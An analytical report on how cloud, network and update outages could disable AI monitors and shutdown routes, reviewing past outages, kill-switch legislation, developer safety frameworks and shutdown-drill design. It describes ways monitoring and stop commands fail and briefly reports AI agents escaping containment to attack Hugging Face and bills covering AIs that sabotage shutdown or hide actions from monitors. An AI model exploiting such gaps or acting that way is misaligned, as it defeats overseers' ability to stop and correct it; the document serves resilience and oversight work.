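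Bernaille (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, traces the failure to a default setting in Ubuntu, the version of Linux on Datadog's machines. The setting installed security updates automatically between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC. Datadog had its own way of applying updates, but nobody had turned this one off. That morning's update restarted the program that manages a machine's network settings, and as it restarted, the program deleted rules that Datadog's other software had added. This took more than 60% of Datadog's machines offline.

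Ordinary tests would have missed the fault because it appeared only when the network program restarted on a machine that was already working. On a new or rebooted machine, the program starts before the other software adds its rules, so there is nothing to delete.

According to *2023-03-08 Incident* (Lê-Quôc, 2023), customers couldn't reach Datadog from 06:03, and their Datadog monitors stopped sending alerts. The website came back at 09:13, but the last services weren't working again until 08:58 the next day, almost 27 hours after the outage began. An AI company that used Datadog to watch its agents could have lost that monitoring whichever of the five regions it had chosen, and having accounts in two of them wouldn't have helped.

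The three clouds reacted differently to the fault. AWS treated the disconnected machines as broken and replaced them, and everything on their local disks was lost. By 08:00 it had replaced about 60% of those in one region. Google's and Microsoft's clouds left the machines running without a network. If AI agents had been running on the machines, those on AWS would have stopped but could have resumed their saved tasks on the replacements. Agents on the other two clouds could have continued any work that needed only local files and a local model. An engineer couldn't have reached them over the network but could still have stopped them through the cloud provider, since Datadog was able to restart the machines that way.

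Machines with the previous version of Ubuntu, less than a tenth of the fleet, kept their connections. Running a second operating system version would therefore have protected Datadog better than its second and third clouds did, though staff would have had to maintain both versions.

Even then, the surviving machines must be able to do useful work without the others. When Datadog lost 50% to 60% of the machines in its clusters, nearly all the functions its customers use stopped working, partly because some of its databases work only while a majority of their copies can reach each other. A licence server that needs two of three machines to agree has the same weakness. If each machine independently had a 60% chance of going offline, two or more would stay online only 35% of the time.

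### A safeguard that was the shared cause

CrowdStrike sells security software that customers install on every computer they want to protect. On 19 July 2024, the company sent an update to the data its Windows software uses to recognise attacks. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the main flaw was a mismatch in the number of inputs in a feature for detecting new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* explains that the software tried to read memory outside its limits and crashed Windows.

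The faulty CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The disruption was still very wide because so many large organisations used CrowdStrike. It didn't matter which cloud or building a computer was in, and Microsoft had to work with both AWS and Google Cloud on repairs. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC the same day, but that couldn't revive computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

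If a bad update to an AI monitor crashed the agents' own machines in this way, the agents would at least stop too. But the CrowdStrike fault could have disabled only the overseers. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert* (2024) lists Mac and Linux computers as unaffected. AI models usually run on Linux servers, while many office workers use Windows, so an agent could have kept working that morning while the computers of the people responsible for it were down.

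This is a reason to give staff more than one kind of computer for stopping an AI. A single Mac or Linux laptop with the right credentials would have been enough to do so during the CrowdStrike outage. Updates to the monitor should also reach the AI's machines and the operators' machines on different days.

### Drones, a cable and a cleanup job

Some shared causes of failure are physical. In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the US and Israel, drones hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Haranas. Weeks later, more drone activity disrupted AWS's sites there, and customers had to move their work to other data centres.

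Providers place data centres apart so that one fire or flood won't reach two of them. But an attacker can hit several on the same day, and a backup in the neighbouring country may be within range of the same weapons. Protection against attack therefore depends on political as well as geographic distance. An operator in the Gulf would have needed a second monitor on another continent, which might conflict with laws or contracts about where its data can go.

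Customers who moved an AI service to a new region would also have had to set up its filters, logs, alerts and stop routes there, and staff in a hurry might have put that off.

Google's London outage in October 2026 began at a single site, when an underground cable fault cut the main electricity supply to a data centre in one of the region's three zones. Power didn't come back at once because a misconfigured industrial controller hadn't checked both for low voltage and for the position of a circuit breaker. Haranas reports that services had problems for about six hours and that the customers affected included HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail.

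That controller's job was probably to switch over to backup power. If so, the main and backup supplies shared a point of failure, because the backup could not take over if the controller failed.

A monitor with a working copy in another London zone had a good chance of surviving this outage, and one with a copy in another region had a better chance. But the affected services included load balancing and virtual networks, which customers often use to direct traffic to a backup, so a backup copy could be running but unreachable.

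Separate sites can also become unreachable together if they share a block of internet addresses. In February 2026, a cleanup job at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address block that customers had brought to its network. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of the total, and the disruption lasted six hours. If a company had run its monitor in three clouds but its agents reached all three through one of those blocks, the agents would have lost contact with every copy even though all three were still working. Haranas adds that customers may not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of the disruption.

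### Outages that merely coincide

When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had simultaneous outages in September 2026, it would have been natural to suspect a shared cause. But three large services will sometimes fail together by chance, and how often depends on what counts as "together". If each has some kind of incident on one day in five, and the incidents are independent, all three will have one on the same day about three times a year:

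0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 365 = 2.9 days

If each service is instead completely down 1% of the time, and they fail independently, all three will be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. A long overlap of complete outages is therefore much stronger evidence of a connection than three incident reports with the same date. The one-in-five and 1% figures are invented, and readers can replace them with figures from the services' own incident histories.

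Two outages can be connected without sharing a cause. When one chatbot goes down, some of its users try another, and the extra load can slow that one down or crash it. Rausand and Lundteigen classify this as a cascading failure. Moving the second chatbot to another cloud wouldn't protect it from the extra load, but spare capacity or a limit on new requests might.

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would compare the exact start times, the kinds of error and the state of other customers on the same clouds. A fault in a common supplier should also affect unrelated companies. In a cascade, the second service's traffic should rise before it fails. Postmortems from the developers would be the best evidence, because the cause may be an ordinary software bug that outsiders cannot see.

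A company that uses one developer's model as the agent and another's as the monitor needs to know whether simultaneous failures were a coincidence or had a shared cause. It may spend money separating systems that were already separate if it mistakes a coincidence for a shared cause, and both models may fail again in the next outage if it overlooks a real one.

### Where the models run

Leading developers already spread their models across several companies' data centres. Anthropic said in 2025 that it ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and customers can use Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft's cloud but has since made agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

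Running a model on different kinds of chips protects against some software faults as well as chip shortages. A compiler bug like the one that affected Claude in 2025 is specific to one kind of chip, so copies on other chips should be unaffected. But a mistake in the model's training is present in every copy, wherever it runs.

Contracts with several providers also don't guarantee that a service can move between them in an emergency, because the remaining sites need enough spare capacity. If three equal sites each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other two would need to run at 120%. Some requests would wait or fail, and these could include the monitor's requests unless the operator had given them priority. Two sites can carry the full load of three only if none of the three normally runs above 67%.

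Many cloud services offer a global endpoint, a single address for requests from anywhere. The provider decides which region handles each request, usually based on free capacity. If a region fails, new requests can go elsewhere without the customer doing anything. But the customer may not know which region handled a particular request, which makes it harder to work out afterwards whether a failed filter or missing log affected it.

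Safeguards can differ between regions too. For Google's Model Armor filter, Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists what customers get if they require their data to stay within one country or jurisdiction:

| Region | Harmful content | Attempts to hijack the model | Sensitive data | Malicious links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| London | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
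| Tokyo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul | No | No | Yes | No |

A company that kept that requirement when it moved its AI from Frankfurt to Seoul during an outage would lose most of its filtering, even though the AI would work normally and no component would have failed. Google lets customers in the limited regions drop part of the requirement in exchange for fuller filtering. These customers should decide before an outage whether they would rather give up that part of the requirement or the fuller filtering.

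### More places to run and more places to stop

Spreading oversight across sites makes it more likely that a working monitor or stop route exists somewhere. Spreading the AI does the same for the AI, and a stop command then has to reach every copy. Suppose each site is up 99% of the time, each delivery of a stop command succeeds 99% of the time, and all failures are independent:

| Sites running the AI | Chance that at least one is up | Chance that a stop command reaches all of them |
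|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 97% |
| 10 | Practically 100% | 90% |
| 20 | Practically 100% | 82% |

With ten sites, users almost never lose the service, but about one stop command in ten fails to reach at least one site. The operator can send the command again, and most of the AI copies missed the first time would probably stop at the second attempt. A site that has lost its link to the operator may stay out of reach for hours, and its copy could keep running if it needs nothing from outside the site.

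If every stop command goes through one central system that works 99% of the time and always reaches all ten sites when it does, the chance of a complete stop goes back up to 99%. The other 1% of the time, all ten copies keep running. Separate deliveries fail more often, but a failure usually leaves only one copy running. The average number of copies left running is the same in both cases, 0.1 per attempt. The central system is better if even one surviving copy could do serious damage, but separate deliveries are safer if the harm grows quickly with the number of copies.

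Cloud providers make some of this choice for their customers through the design of their own systems. For example, AWS's regions depend on one control plane for changes to permissions, so an engineer who planned to stop agents in ten regions by removing their permissions would depend on that control plane for all ten.

With leases, adding sites doesn't lower the chance of stopping all of them, because a site that loses contact stops when its lease expires. But putting a licence server at every site would bring back the delivery problem, since each server would need to receive the order to stop renewing.

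The operator also needs an accurate list of where the AI is running. The list changes by the minute during a failover, and the system that keeps it may be in the region that failed. A new copy could start at an eleventh site just after the engineer sends stop commands to the other ten. As with automatic restarts, the engineer should block new copies first.

A stricter rule would let the AI start only in regions where its monitor, logs and stop routes have passed a recent test. This rule would have kept the AI out of Seoul in the earlier example. It also leaves fewer regions where the AI can run in an emergency, so users would sometimes lose a service that could have stayed up. That tradeoff seems reasonable for an agent that can delete databases, but not for an AI that is a hospital's only way to sort urgent patients.

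## What laws and developers require, and what has been tested

Companies can adopt leases, emergency accounts and backup monitors voluntarily. These cost money and sometimes interrupt the service, so some companies will probably adopt them only if the law requires it. A law that only requires a stop button may not cover outages. It would if it required the stop to work without the usual power, network and login, or required the AI to halt by itself when it loses them.

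### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a way to stop high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used for hiring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. The category would include an AI that controls safety equipment in a power grid, but usually not an agent that tidies a software company's code branches.

| Article | What a high-risk system needs | Open question in an outage |
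|---|---|---|
| 12 | The ability to record events automatically throughout its life | May the system keep running when it can't save its records? |
| 14(4)(e) | A way for the people overseeing it to intervene, or to halt it in a safe state | Does the stop have to work when the network or login service is down? |
| 15(4) | As much resilience as possible to errors and faults, in the system or its surroundings | Does the resilience have to extend to monitors and stop routes? |

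Article 14 describes the stop as "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A button that relies on a network can't halt anything when that network is down, so a regulator could reasonably find that a system with no other stop breaks the rule. The provider could reply that Article 14 requires only appropriate and proportionate oversight, and that a button which works 99.9% of the time is good enough. The wording supports either reading. Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may do it, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

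Article 15 comes closest to an outage rule, but it mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as options. A company might try to satisfy it by running the AI in two regions and its monitor in only one, which would make the AI more likely to run unmonitored. A better reading is that any oversight tools the provider builds into the system are part of the system and need the same resilience. That reading is harder to apply to the customer's own login service or paging system.

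Under the Act's original timetable, these articles would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, regulators have had little or no time to decide how the articles apply during an outage.

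### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a law to guarantee that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. A supporter of the proposal argues, in a statement published by Lieu's office, that no existing law guarantees this.

The sponsor's text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) require large AI companies to maintain a technical capability to do four things:

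- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The requirement would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to introduce it again.

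The bill has no provision on outages, independent power or networks, or drills. A court could still hold that a company whose stop command fails whenever the login service is down hasn't maintained the capability. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a cloud outage blocked every stop command for 15 hours, an agent acting every five seconds would take 10,800 actions in that time, and the company would apparently not have violated the bill if it built a working second route within the next 30 days.

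This allowance makes sense because a company that expects a fine for every fault it finds may avoid looking. But the 30 days start at discovery and the bill doesn't require tests, so a company could first discover the defect in an emergency. Congress could keep the allowance for faults found in drills and remove it for faults that cause a real stop to fail.

The bill would also let DHS order a slowdown or shutdown, but only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents include an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from a monitor, or pursuing goals that nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A power cut that disables the monitor isn't a covered incident, so DHS couldn't use this provision to order a slowdown or shutdown merely because nobody could see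 what an AI was doing.

A government order to stop an AI system works only if someone at the company receives it, but the bill doesn't require a person on call or a second line of communication with DHS. Staff would also need a way to verify an order when email and the usual phones are down, because otherwise a forged one could shut down a working service.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Cutting the power could stop the AI but also destroy telemetry still held in memory. DHS would then use an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review to verify that the AI had stopped. During an outage, inspectors may have to visit the site because telemetry could arrive hours late.

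Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. One day's fine at the higher rate equals about 15 days' revenue from the technology for a company that earns $500 million a year from it, but less than four hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The fine may therefore do little to make the largest companies prepare.

The bill better addresses services that can't simply stop. When writing its rules, DHS would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving the work to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

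Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch on advanced models but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to advance the bill by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Stopping that software could harm patients, but a power cut could also stop it, so hospitals need a way to work without it whether or not the law requires a switch.

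Lieu writes in support of the AI Kill Switch Act that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". By that standard, the bill should require companies to practise their procedures before an emergency. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which would be a natural place for this requirement.

### How common stop rules and stops are

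Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and none of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. The proportion depends on which documents were sampled, and a narrow rule counts as much as the EU AI Act. The lack of complete rules on resuming is a problem after any outage, because an AI system can restart before its monitor does.

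Many existing duties concern reporting. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (Carlucci et al.). These reports can help prevent later incidents, but they come too late to stop one in progress, such as an agent deleting databases.

Lawmakers have written more specific rules for other machines. In 1893, according to Perez, Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. A comparable AI rule might require any agent that can delete customer data to stop within ten minutes of losing contact with its monitor. An inspector could test compliance by disconnecting the monitor and timing how long the agent takes to stop.

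Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, such as its software, its credentials and its cloud provider. Authorities would also gain emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. The duty would work better in an outage if it also required these ways of stopping the agent to be independent. For example, it could require at least one way to stop the agent to work while the main identity provider and the cloud's control plane are both down.

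Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI that is causing harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified about 1,400 reported incidents, using a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. No one stopped the AI in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis.

The true share of dangerous events that people fail to stop may be lower than 80%, because a system stopped early may cause no harm to report. Suppose people stop 50 of every 100 dangerous events, and a stopped event is only a quarter as likely to be recorded as an unstopped one. If the records include all 50 unstopped events, they would include only 12 or 13 stopped ones, so about 80% of the recorded events would be unstopped.

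Using two models is a useful check, but models can share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of leading models on a different task. If each of Perez's two models misclassified 10% of incidents and their errors were that strongly correlated, both would be wrong on about 6% of incidents, or roughly 73. Comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistakes where both chose the same wrong category.

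In incidents where a system could have been stopped but wasn't, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional means to stop it if the harm was to information, finances or society at large. They mostly lacked the technical means if the harm was physical or an AI agent was involved. Giving an official the authority to stop an agent would do little in those cases unless someone also built a working way to do it. The 80% figure doesn't count outages separately, so it doesn't show how often an outage prevented a stop.

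### What developers' frameworks leave out

Leading developers also publish their own safety rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Carlucci and colleagues combined these with risk reports, other company documents and legislation to describe one generic developer. Their findings cover only the contents of public documents, so they don't show what any particular company does.

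They examined the description with STECA, a method for finding gaps in an early system design. For each safety action, they noted who takes it, what it controls, and what feedback the person or system receives. This produced a table of 21 actions and about 50 points on completeness and consistency. The documents cover monitoring and access controls fairly thoroughly, but four actions have no named owner, including the decision to pause an AI, restrict it or move its work elsewhere.

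The entry for pausing also lacks a feedback channel. According to the documents, the company can pause a model if its confidence in the system drops far enough. Losing the monitor should lower that confidence, but no document in the analysis identifies who would be told of the loss and act on it. The public record is clearer about who can expand an AI's use, since it states that an executive safety officer can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit.

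The composite description has no plan for losing the monitoring system, the identity provider or a cloud region. The closest it comes is the option to fall back to a weaker, more trusted model or a human-led process. This isn't evidence that no plans exist, because Carlucci and colleagues weren't looking for outage plans and companies may keep theirs private. OpenAI's Control Room and Anthropic's auto mode both block activity when a check is missing, so both companies have considered the problem for those systems. But a company can change this setting in a software update, and neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor SB 53 would clearly forbid it.

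The second method, STPA, looks for instructions that become unsafe in a particular situation, such as a stop command that comes too late. With the 30-minute delay before human review, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions before anyone reads the case. If an outage delays the records by another hour, the total rises to 1,080.

The researchers used a third method, FRAM, to study how safeguards weaken during ordinary work. Staff add exceptions to the permission rules and remove monitoring rules that haven't caught anything. Each change seems reasonable, but together they leave less protection. An outage could speed this up if staff loosen a rule to restore service and then forget to tighten it again.

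FRAM also showed that replacing the AI with a newer model can create a sudden mismatch between the monitor and the new model, because the company calibrated the monitor to the old one. An outage could cause the same problem if the agent's work moves to a backup model. The monitor might run normally but be worse at recognising the backup's mistakes. A company can reduce this risk by testing the monitor with every model that could serve as a backup.

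The study's constraint that no technical dependency may prevent an emergency shutdown is stricter than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act. Taken literally, it would forbid a company from deploying an agent if every way of stopping it went through one login service. The company could comply by adding a way to stop the agent that uses separate credentials, or a lease that expires without anyone logging in.

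All three methods rely on judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that other analysts would probably produce different lists of hazards. They used language models to help read documents and suggest scenarios, and they didn't rank the hazards because the necessary data isn't public. Published documents describe how people are supposed to work, which may differ from what they do in practice. Anthropic said in an April 2026 risk report that it hadn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations detect the behaviour of misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers didn't intend.

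### Two stops in the summer of 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios headline that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, but the headline doesn't establish how long the withdrawal took.

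This is good evidence that a large developer can withdraw a public model at short notice when its staff, logins and networks are working. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied, so disagreement about whether a stop is justified doesn't have to delay it.

The withdrawal also shows that stopping everything can be easier than stopping selectively. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality to obey the order more narrowly. Similarly, an engineer who wants to stop one faulty agent needs a record of the machine and credentials it uses. If an outage makes that record unavailable, the engineer may have to stop every agent in the company.

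However, the withdrawal left most of the problems in an outage untested:

| Condition in June 2026 | What remains untested |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's infrastructure was apparently working | Whether the company could withdraw a model during a login, network or control-plane failure |
| The order concerned access to two models | Whether scripts, sub-agents and queued tasks that the models had already started would also stop |
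| Other models remained available | Whether essential services could manage without any AI |
| The models didn't resist, as far as anyone has reported | Whether the stop would work on a model that tried to evade it |

The restart was more careful than the stop. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, and it restored access in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Perez notes that current stop rules almost entirely neglect this kind of evidence-based reopening. After an outage, the evidence could be a check that the monitor, logs and stop command all work again.

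The second case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI failed to contain its own agents while testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

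Perez's account doesn't suggest that an outage was to blame, but the case shows the value of a safeguard outside the AI company. Hugging Face had its own security staff and tools, so the failure of OpenAI's containment didn't disable them, and an outage at OpenAI probably wouldn't have either. However, Hugging Face could only block the agents from its own systems, not shut them down on OpenAI's machines.

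The breach helped to inspire Lieu and Moran's bill, which they introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a structured test, which the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill could therefore leave out AI companies' internal agents, even though those agents may have access to the code of their own safeguards.

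### What a useful shutdown drill would measure

Neither of these events was a rehearsal. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI developers set clear escalation rules and test them in regular exercises. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A company needs to set its threshold before the drill, for example ten minutes without a working monitor. Otherwise the organisers have to tell staff that the emergency has begun, and staff don't practise deciding that for themselves, which is one of the hardest decisions.

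Cloud companies already rehearse outages. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to fix problems. Facebook regularly rehearsed the loss of a service, a data centre or a whole region, but before its October 2021 outage it had never rehearsed the loss of its backbone.

Those exercises test whether a service keeps running, whereas an AI shutdown drill has to test whether the AI stops and stays stopped. A company that does well in those exercises may find a shutdown drill harder, because it has built software that quickly replaces any part of the service that stops running.

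For a realistic drill, the company could set up an agent with five sub-agents to move dummy customer records between databases in two regions. At a time the staff on call don't know in advance, the organisers would disconnect the monitor and block the usual login, the chat service and access to the cloud's control plane. They would then measure:

| Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Time until someone notices that the monitor is silent | The missing-heartbeat alarm and the backup route to a person |
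| Time from noticing to deciding | The threshold, and whether the person on shift may act alone |
| Time from the decision to the last action by any agent | The stop routes, including their effect on sub-agents |
| Agents that come back within 24 hours | Automatic restarts, standby copies and queued tasks |
| Share of the agents' actions that appear in the surviving logs | Buffers and the second log store |
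| Records left in the wrong database, and time to repair them | Whether the agents stopped in a safe state |
| Time until staff can safely restart the work | The checks on the monitor, logs and stop command |

The separate times matter because the switch itself may cause little of the delay. Suppose staff notice the silent monitor after 3 minutes and take 12 to decide what to do. They then spend 5 minutes on a stop route that doesn't work and 2 on a second route that does. All six agents keep acting for those 22 minutes and take a total of 1,584 actions. Cutting the second route to 35 seconds, the longest Control Room takes, would save less than a minute and a half. Letting the person on shift decide alone could save much more.

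A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. A company that runs monthly drills for a year and stops every agent each time can be 95% confident only that the stop fails less than about 22% of the time. With weekly drills, the figure falls to about 6%. Both figures assume that the drills resemble real outages, so the company should vary which systems fail and include combinations, such as the identity provider and the main phone network together.

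Some failures are hard to reproduce. A customer can't switch off AWS's control plane, but it can block its own staff from reaching the control plane. This tests whether staff can manage without it, but won't reveal unknown dependencies inside AWS, such as several services' reliance on DynamoDB in October 2025. Providers could help by telling customers which services their emergency tools depend on, or by offering a test region where customers can rehearse a failure.

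The drill can also cause an outage, as Cloudflare's kill switch did in December 2025. A sensible drill starts with test agents and then stops a small group of real ones at a quiet time, with someone ready to reverse the change. Some drills also need to happen at night or on a holiday, when fewer people are available. If the agents serve a hospital or a bank, its staff should take part, because they will have to work without the AI.

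Outsiders need some of the drill results to judge whether a company's shutdown mechanism works, but a full list of failures would help an attacker. For similar safety data, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence. For shutdown drills, a company could publish its typical and longest shutdown times, the share of agents that restarted, and the kinds of outage it simulated. The auditor would also see which shutdown routes failed and check in the next drill that the company had repaired them.
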